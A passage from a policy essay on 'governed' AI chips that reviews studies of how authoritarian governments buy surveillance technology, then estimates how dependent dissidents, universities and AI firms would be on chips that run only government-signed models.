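| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | About 62% smaller |
| Cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear change |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | No clear change |

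The most persuasive finding is that police AI was associated with fewer protests but other public AI was not. If well-run, modern local governments simply had fewer protests, AI in hospitals should have been associated with fewer protests too.

These results are weaker than the finding about purchases. In two of the four versions of the calculation, the 25% reduction was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers accept. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not close to random, and police who bought facial recognition may have adopted other methods at the same time. Prefectures with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest in average weather, and had less only when the weather was noticeably better for protest than usual.

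Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. This lends some support to critics' fear that automation lets a government control people with fewer staff who might refuse orders. But the study did not measure whether officers had refused orders.

### Who imports surveillance AI

*AI-tocracy* found that winning a police contract after unrest roughly tripled the likelihood that a Chinese company began exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, collected 1,636 international deals from company announcements and news reports covering 2008 to 2021. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

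Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals each, against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while mature democracies averaged 1.6 with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones.

China might sell more of everything to certain countries, so the economists used its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics, as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI. The economists found no such difference for American surveillance exports.

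In years when unrest was one standard deviation higher, autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a surveillance deal with a Chinese company. There was no such increase in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States, or in imports of China's other advanced technologies. Arms imports from China followed a similar pattern, which makes it more likely that these governments were buying tools of control and not just modernising.

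This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Chinese prefectures. The estimates are right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the simplest version falls just below it. The economists had no equivalent of the weather method here. City surveillance systems can take a long time to negotiate, so some deals may have been under way before the unrest began. The data also leave out any deal that neither side announced, and include some sales to private buyers.

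In the study, one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With only six such changes, the difference could be due to chance. If the six had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, at most one would have been among the heavier importers about 11% of the time.

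Elections also became less free in countries that imported surveillance AI from China during unrest and, less clearly, in countries that imported it from the United States. Beraja and colleagues think it more likely that governments tightening political control both imported the technology and made elections less free, so they don't treat the imports as the cause.

### Surveillance and political arrests

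Neither study by Beraja and colleagues tracked what police did to individuals. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) comes closer. In Xu's theory, people hide their opposition, so a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mild critics has to keep everyone fairly content with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content.

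Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China built in phases. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras.

Some counties got each phase earlier than others, so Xu could compare changes in the early counties with changes elsewhere over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between counties but assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

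After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4% to 12% more in early counties than elsewhere, depending on the statistical model, while spending on welfare and agriculture grew less. Pilot counties in the camera phase recorded about 0.095 more political prisoners a year. The average across all counties was 0.13, and Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling.

That doubling is a small increase in absolute terms. An extra 0.095 prisoners per county each year is about one per county per decade, or some 60 a year across all 660 pilot counties. The prisoner list draws on reports from human rights organisations, which miss many cases. Comparing counties over time removes some of the resulting bias.

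The spending result also has problems. Most of the money pays for ordinary policing, and the data end in 2007, two years after the first phase was complete. Xu identified the early counties from a list of about 40 prefectures whose police had won a ministry award for finishing on time. Police who were motivated enough to win the award might have increased their spending anyway.

By 2017, pilot and other counties had similar numbers of political prisoners again. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either idea. Chen and Zhan similarly found, in the more recent *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, that surveillance makes people in China more compliant with everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to it.

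### Cutting people off or watching them

Research on internet access is more relevant to a chip rule in one respect, since a government that cuts the connection is withholding a service and not just watching its users. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, compared parts of Syria during the civil war and found that more of the state's violence was aimed at particular individuals where people had better internet access, while the violence was more indiscriminate where access was limited.

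Gohdes argues that the government faced a trade-off, because cutting the internet made it harder for opponents to organise but also deprived the security services of the messages they used to find people. The evidence is consistent with this, though heavy fighting could produce the same pattern by destroying connections and killing people indiscriminately in the same places. In *Repression in the Digital Age* (2024), Gohdes reports that nationwide internet disruptions are associated with more state repression in other countries too.

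### Huawei's projects in autocracies and democracies

Most of these studies concern equipment built mainly for surveillance. States would acquire governed chips for other reasons, so a study of general-purpose technology is more useful. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examines projects by Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company that sells ordinary networks as well as surveillance systems. It covers 153 projects between 2000 and 2017, according to *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary by CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford.

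Governments that buy from Huawei differ from those that don't, so Carter and Carter could not just compare the two groups. They used generalised synthetic controls, a method that estimates what would have happened in each recipient country without the Huawei project, based on the country's own earlier record and on countries that had no project. Any later gap between the actual and estimated outcomes counts as the project's effect.

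The projects led to more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies. Digital repression here covers filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for online posts. An earlier working paper by Carter and Carter, which covered only Africa, found that human rights abuses may have fallen slightly in democracies after Huawei projects, though that estimate was less consistent. Autocracies received 81% of the transfers in that paper.

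This is the best statistical support for the view that the same equipment has different effects under different governments. Carter and Carter also cite earlier studies that found no link between Chinese engagement in general and state repression, which limits broader claims about China's influence.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of built-in controls, however. Some of the increase could come from wider internet use, because a new mobile network brings more people online and a government that always punished critics will then arrest more of them for what they post. A descriptive survey of 11 African countries, reported by the South China Morning Post, found that governments frequently used public-safety cameras to monitor opponents, but it wasn't designed to separate causes either.

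### What carries over to chips

These studies are evidence that authoritarian governments spend money on technical means of control when they face unrest, and at least in China they do so within months. They also seem willing to replace police officers with software. A ministry that held the signing keys for its country's chips would therefore have a motive to seek new means of control.

It is less clear that the ministry would want to use governed chips this way. Facial recognition is valuable because people in a crowd are anonymous, and Xu's theory is about governments that do not know who their opponents are. A ministry in dispute with a university already knows who and where its opponent is. It would learn nothing new by shutting down the university's accelerators, so a chip rule would appeal to it only if the rule took less effort or drew less attention than an order. None of these studies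 measures how much governments want such an alternative.

Workload logs fit the research better, since they would give officials information they lack. Gohdes's trade-off may apply here too. A government that stopped a laboratory's chips would also stop the record of the laboratory's work, so it might prefer to leave them running and watch. If so, critics have at least as much reason to worry about logs as about off-switches.

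The results also concern street protesters rather than owners of AI accelerators. Protests involve large numbers of people, and the police respond with equipment that covers a whole city. AI accelerators have few owners, and a government might come into conflict with one of them in a year with few protests. The protest data don't show how it would treat that owner.

Nobody can use these studies to estimate how often governments would abuse chip rules. That would require counting how often officials could have refused a licence and how often they did so for political reasons. An extra 0.7 police contracts after 18 episodes of unrest cannot be converted into either count. The Huawei result is an average change in repression after a project, so it does not show what share of governments misused what they bought.

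### A study that could measure misuse

Suppose universities and firms that own AI chips needed a new licence from a domestic authority every 90 days. Researchers could list public disputes between these owners and the government, such as an open letter from professors or a speech in which a company's founder criticised a regulator. They would then compare licence refusals and delays before and after each dispute, for the owners involved and for similar owners with no dispute.

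If refusals rose from 2% to 7% of renewals among owners in a dispute, and from 2% to 3% among other owners, the disputes would account for four points of the five-point rise. The timing of licence renewals would help to establish the cause. Renewal dates would be fixed up to three months ahead, so whether a renewal fell just before or just after a dispute would be close to chance, unless critics waited until they had renewed before speaking out.

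Researchers would also have to rule out honest refusals, since a firm in trouble with the government might really have broken a safety rule. They could check countries where a foreign body issued the licences. If refusals rose after disputes there too, local politics would probably not explain the rise.

Finding enough cases would be difficult. Researchers would need about 460 renewals in each group to reliably tell a refusal rate of 7% from one of 3%. If 30 institutions a year fell out with the government, and each had one renewal in the following 90 days, collecting 460 cases from a single country would take about 15 years. Counting each chip separately would not help, because a ministry would probably decide on all of an institution's chips at once.

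Even a complete record of licence renewals would miss owners who kept quiet because they feared losing their licence. It also would not show whether the chips had made repression worse, since the ministry might have punished the same owners in another way without them. A phased introduction like the Golden Shield's would be better for testing this. If some provinces adopted licences years before others, researchers could count all the laboratories and firms that officials punished by any means and see whether the total rose faster in the early provinces.

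A similar study might be possible today with China's model filings. The authorities publish a list of the AI services that pass, and researchers could check whether companies that had clashed with officials waited longer than others. They would also need the dates of every application, because the list leaves out those that failed or stalled.

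## How far dissidents, universities and firms depend on governed chips

Few people whom authoritarian governments punish for their politics own a data-centre accelerator. A chip rule can harm them only if they need a governed chip or a service that runs on one. Some could manage without such chips, but a company that trains AI models could not.

### What runs on a personal computer

To run a model at full speed, a computer has to hold the model's parameters in fast memory. A model with *N* parameters of *b* bits each takes up *N* × *b*/8 bytes. Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter, and people who run them at home usually compress them to about 4 bits, which makes the models somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB and fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB, or at least seven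 accelerators with 80 GB each.

The table applies this formula to four current open-weight models.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | One 24 GB gaming card |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion, plus a lookup table | 17.5 GB, with the table on disk | One 24 GB gaming card |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 374 GB | Five 80 GB accelerators |
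| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 1,370 GB | Eighteen 80 GB accelerators |

Alibaba released the Qwen4 model on 4 December 2026. According to Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026), anyone can download it without registering or accepting terms. The 4-bit files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests, at 20.5 to 24.7 GB according to *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models. The guide recommends one of the smaller versions for 24 GB devices. The files would fit on a memory stick, so one person with a good connection could supply many others.

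A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. According to the University of Virginia's *GPU Memory Requirements*, an older Google model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, needs 17.6 GB to handle about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 61 GB to handle 128,000. A gaming card could therefore run that model to translate a leaflet or edit an article, but not to read a thick file of leaked documents all at once. Newer designs such as Qwen4 use much less memory for long texts.

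People with less money can compress models further. *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (Bartlett, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 7.2 GB, small enough for a gaming card that sells second-hand for about $300. Quality dropped noticeably, with the model getting 12 of 47 items right on one test, against 19 for the ordinary 4-bit version.

At the other extreme, Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a computer with a single RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card, and a large amount of ordinary memory. This works because such models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so the rest can sit in slower memory. The model needs the five accelerators in the table to run at normal speed. An owner who accepts slower output could do without them, although a machine with that much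 memory is expensive. MiniMax M4, which らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 マルチモーダルMoE* (2026) lists at 2.74 trillion parameters, is too large for almost any individual to run.

### How much a dissident would lose

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on one top gaming card, then under $2,500, matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, provides some evidence of this for open-weight models in general. It found them 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions are secret.

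Even an 18-month gap would matter little for most of what a dissident is likely to want from a model, such as translating, drafting, summarising documents or fixing a website. It would matter more for tasks at the edge of what AI can do, such as finding security flaws in a phone.

A dissident in China may be restricted more by the model than by the chip. A Chinese developer that also runs a public chatbot has good reason to train its models to avoid forbidden subjects, and a downloaded copy could still avoid them. The dissident could instead use a foreign model such as Gemma, or one that somebody has retrained. The graphics card would not check either model for a regulator's signature.

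Many people have only a phone, and an ordinary phone cannot run a model that needs 15 GB of memory. vLLM, which makes software for running models, lists a version of the smallest Gemma 4 model at about 4 GB. Some phones could hold that version, but it is much less capable. A critic of the government in Myanmar or Ethiopia may be unable to buy a $2,500 graphics card. These people depend on services that somebody else hosts.

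### Services that run on governed chips

A chip rule could affect dissidents through the AI services they use, depending on where those services run. In China, chatbots filed with the government already censor political content, and their providers must report illegal use, so requiring their chips to run only approved models would hardly change what a dissident gets from them. The rule also would not affect foreign chatbots reached through a VPN.

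Small, unofficial services inside the country are most at risk. Suppose someone rents or buys a server with eight accelerators, installs an uncensored open-weight model, and gives a few hundred people access. If the chips ran only signed models, this one would not run. The operator could move the service to gaming cards, but it would be slower and serve fewer people. The police could also close the service by finding the operator, but a chip rule would block the model on that server even if they never found them.

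It is hard to tell how many such services exist or how many dissidents use them. China's recent campaign against more than 14,000 AI products suggests that unofficial services are common, though political ones may not be.

A chip rule would therefore most harm dissidents who cannot afford their own hardware and rely on an unofficial domestic service. It would have little effect on anyone who has a gaming card or can use a foreign service.

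### What universities need accelerators for

Chinese universities have begun to provide AI as a basic service for everyone on campus. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential*, the University of Science and Technology of China gives each student and staff member 100 million free tokens a day, and Tongji University gives each of its students and staff 100 million a week. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications gave nearly 10,000 new students free accounts with more than ten models.

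By a rough calculation, 10,000 people who used such an allowance in full every day would keep 220 accelerators busy around the clock. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Qwen4 uses about 3.8 billion parameters per token, so 100 million tokens take roughly 7.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. An accelerator that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 32 minutes to process one person's daily allowance.

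The number could be well below 220, because few people will use their full allowance, or well above it, because the university also offers much larger models and chips usually run less efficiently than the calculation assumes. Either way, a campus that uses these models for teaching and ordinary research needs a data centre, and could not replace it with a gaming card in each office.

Research on training large models needs even more. In the earlier example, a limit of 16 linked chips lengthened a university's training run from 5.7 days to 181. The same limit would interfere less with using trained models to answer questions, because most models fit on 16 chips. MiniMax M4 would be an exception because it needs 18 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, though it could fit within the limit on newer accelerators with more memory.

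The research that most annoys officials often needs few chips. A historian of the Communist Party needs only a library and a laptop, and a political scientist can sort thousands of social media posts with a small model on one graphics card. Laboratories that build large models need hundreds of accelerators, but the government wants much of the work they do. A chip rule would be most useful against a laboratory that both annoys officials and needs many chips, such as one training a large model without the required political refusals. Officials could also use the rule to punish a whole university for what a few professors had said, by slowing research unrelated to politics.

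### Who owns the universities' clusters

Yicai Global reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University has built China's largest domestically developed university platform for AI computing, and that Southeast University in Nanjing has a centre made entirely with domestic technology. Sichuan University is building its data centre with the telecommunications company China Unicom. Others have bought foreign chips. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought NVIDIA H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

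If a Chinese authority held the signing keys for Chinese accelerators, Southeast University would be more exposed to government control than the university that bought the H200s, because H200s would not accept Beijing's signature. Universities that followed the government's self-reliance policy by buying Chinese chips would give it more control over their machines. If China Unicom runs the machines at Sichuan, officials could put pressure on the company and might not need to control the chips.

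In the United Arab Emirates, ownership of AI accelerators is probably more concentrated. The American exemption from export licences covers the government and approved companies such as G42, so a university there would most likely depend heavily on one of them for advanced computing power.

These are inferences from who buys and builds the clusters. To measure dependence, researchers would need to know how many accelerators universities in each country own and how much of their work runs on rented ones. Yicai Global's examples also come from well-known universities, and a provincial college may not have a cluster.

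Some laboratories could use gaming cards instead. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of them and connected them to train AI models, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service. This would be slower and more awkward than proper accelerators, but it could sustain a medium-sized project. O'Gara and colleagues also think chip controls should focus on the few frontier developers and leave academics alone. That would spare nearly all universities, if the government holding the keys agreed.

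### Firms that cannot shrink

No collection of gaming cards would match the clusters that train leading models, which O'Gara and colleagues put at more than 100,000 H100s. At the speed used above, 100,000 of these chips would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A group of 16 would take nearly 500 years.

China's largest technology companies are buying computing power on a similar scale. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). It had also planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on NVIDIA chips in 2027, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba has a long-term target of 20 gigawatts of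 data-centre capacity, enough to power and cool about 14 million H100s.

The American restrictions of November 2026 give an early indication of how losing access to chips affects Chinese cloud companies. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its 20-gigawatt target, and Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

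A domestic chip rule could do more damage than this, because it could also stop the chips that companies already own.

A firm whose chips stopped working would find it difficult to replace them, even if the government allowed it to. China Money Network puts the supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at 3.5 million in 2026, against demand for more than five million. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that black-market prices for NVIDIA B300 racks had risen to $2.8 million.

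The shift to Chinese suppliers also changes who could control a firm's chips. AsiaOne reports that Huawei is likely to remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier, and that Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba plans to buy more from T-Head, its own chip unit, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself. If a chip's designer also held its signing keys, Alibaba and ByteDance would hold the keys to some of their own machines. A ministry would have to make them surrender those keys before it could use the chips against them.

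### Whether a government would use chips against firms

A firm can depend on governed chips without being a likely target. Officials want companies such as Alibaba to succeed, and they can't shut off the chips in Alibaba's cloud without also stopping its customers' work. A threat to shut off chips would be more believable against an AI start-up with a single product and few customers. For a large company, a mild restriction is more likely than a shutdown, because slowing its training would punish it without interrupting the services that banks and hospitals use.

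China's campaign against technology firms from 2020 to 2022 is evidence that Beijing will confront its largest companies when it sees a reason to, and that it can do so without governed chips, which weren't yet available. Officials would have little reason to prefer a chip rule unless it offered something their other methods lack. With a firm that trains models, it would let them impose a penalty they could adjust by degrees and lift within a day.

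Dependence on governed chips can also discourage criticism without the government penalising anyone. A founder whose company must renew its chip licences every 90 days may decide not to criticise a regulator. This effect would probably be strongest in start-ups, where one person's remarks could put the whole business at risk.

### Which group is most exposed

Firms that train AI models or run them for customers are the most exposed, followed by universities and then dissidents. These firms need large clusters for nearly everything they sell, cannot fall back on personal hardware, and have competitors who would gain from each month of delay. Start-ups are more exposed than the largest companies, which have other businesses and more influence over officials. An ordinary manufacturer that uses AI to answer customers' emails could run a small model on a few gaming cards, so it ranks nearer the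 bottom.

Universities depend on governed chips less than firms do, because much of their work would continue without accelerators. However, a university laboratory that trains large models is almost as dependent as a start-up and has less money to find a way around a rule. Dissidents depend on the chips least, since most of what they want from AI can run on hardware that the rule would not cover.

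The order changes if the groups are ranked by how much a chip rule would add to a government's existing power over them. Universities come first. In China, their internal models are exempt from filing, many run their own machines, and a chip rule would reach those machines without help from the staff. Firms come second because most already depend on the state for filings, telecommunications licences and approval to buy chips. Dissidents are again last, because the police can already arrest them.

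This ranking counts only the harm from losing computing power. A dissident who loses a chatbot because of a chip rule suffers much less than one who goes to prison because of a tapped phone call. A firm that loses half its chips may recover within a year.

### Rules for consumer chips

Dissidents would be much more exposed if governments extended the rules to consumer hardware. Regulators would have a commercial reason to start with workstation cards, which sit between gaming cards and accelerators. China Money Network reports that Chinese companies have pre-ordered more than two million of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 5500. Extending the rules to these cards would leave regulators one step away from covering gaming cards.

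Even if the controls covered gaming cards, people could still run models on other hardware. Qwen4 runs on Apple's M5 computers, and the DeepSeek experiment relied mostly on ordinary memory. To stop people running unapproved models at home, a government would also need controls in laptops and general-purpose processors, and it would have to wait years for the machines already in homes to wear out. By then it would be policing personal computers, and far more people would have a reason to resist than now own accelerators.

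### Better small models

Small models are improving quickly, which reduces everyone's dependence on large clusters. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At the slowest rate, the university's 181-day training run would shrink to 60 days after one year and 20 days after two, on the same 16 chips. At the fastest rate, it would shrink to three days after one year.

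The university would be able to train the model it wanted, but it would fall further behind laboratories without a limit, because they gain from the same improvements. A dissident or a teacher needs only a model that is good enough, so the improvements let them escape the limit's effects. A firm benefits little, because customers compare its product with the best one available.

Better small models could also make governments stricter. *The Closing Window* argues that if small clusters become able to train dangerous models, governments will have to lower their thresholds or monitor smaller clusters. If someone has trained such a model, governments would also need to monitor every cluster that can run it, perhaps by checking that chips run only approved models. The paper says controls on computing power would probably fail once anyone could train a dangerous model on one consumer GPU. Just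 before that point, governments would have their strongest safety reason to control ordinary people's machines, and an authoritarian government could use that reason as an excuse.

### Moving small buyers to the cloud

*The Closing Window* proposed in August 2026 to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them to the cloud. Universities and small firms would then stop owning chips, which would make them more dependent on governed chips. The paper sets no numerical threshold for a small buyer, but it contrasts small buyers with the largest cloud companies, so a university with 512 accelerators would probably count as small.

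Chinese officials also have an economic reason to pool computing power in large centres. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reported that the country was short of advanced computing power while some of its weaker machines were underused, partly because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. Pooling would help with scheduling, but it would also make more laboratories depend on accounts that someone else can close.

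Consolidation would make these users more exposed to the government, but it would make governed chips less important as a tool of control, since officials could act through the cloud company. The two policies would do most harm if a government first used chip rules to make private clusters troublesome to own and then offered its preferred cloud company as the easy alternative.

A later government could cancel a chip rule with one signed update, but restoring private clusters would take longer. A university that had rented computing power for ten years, for example, would have no machine room and no staff who knew how to run one.
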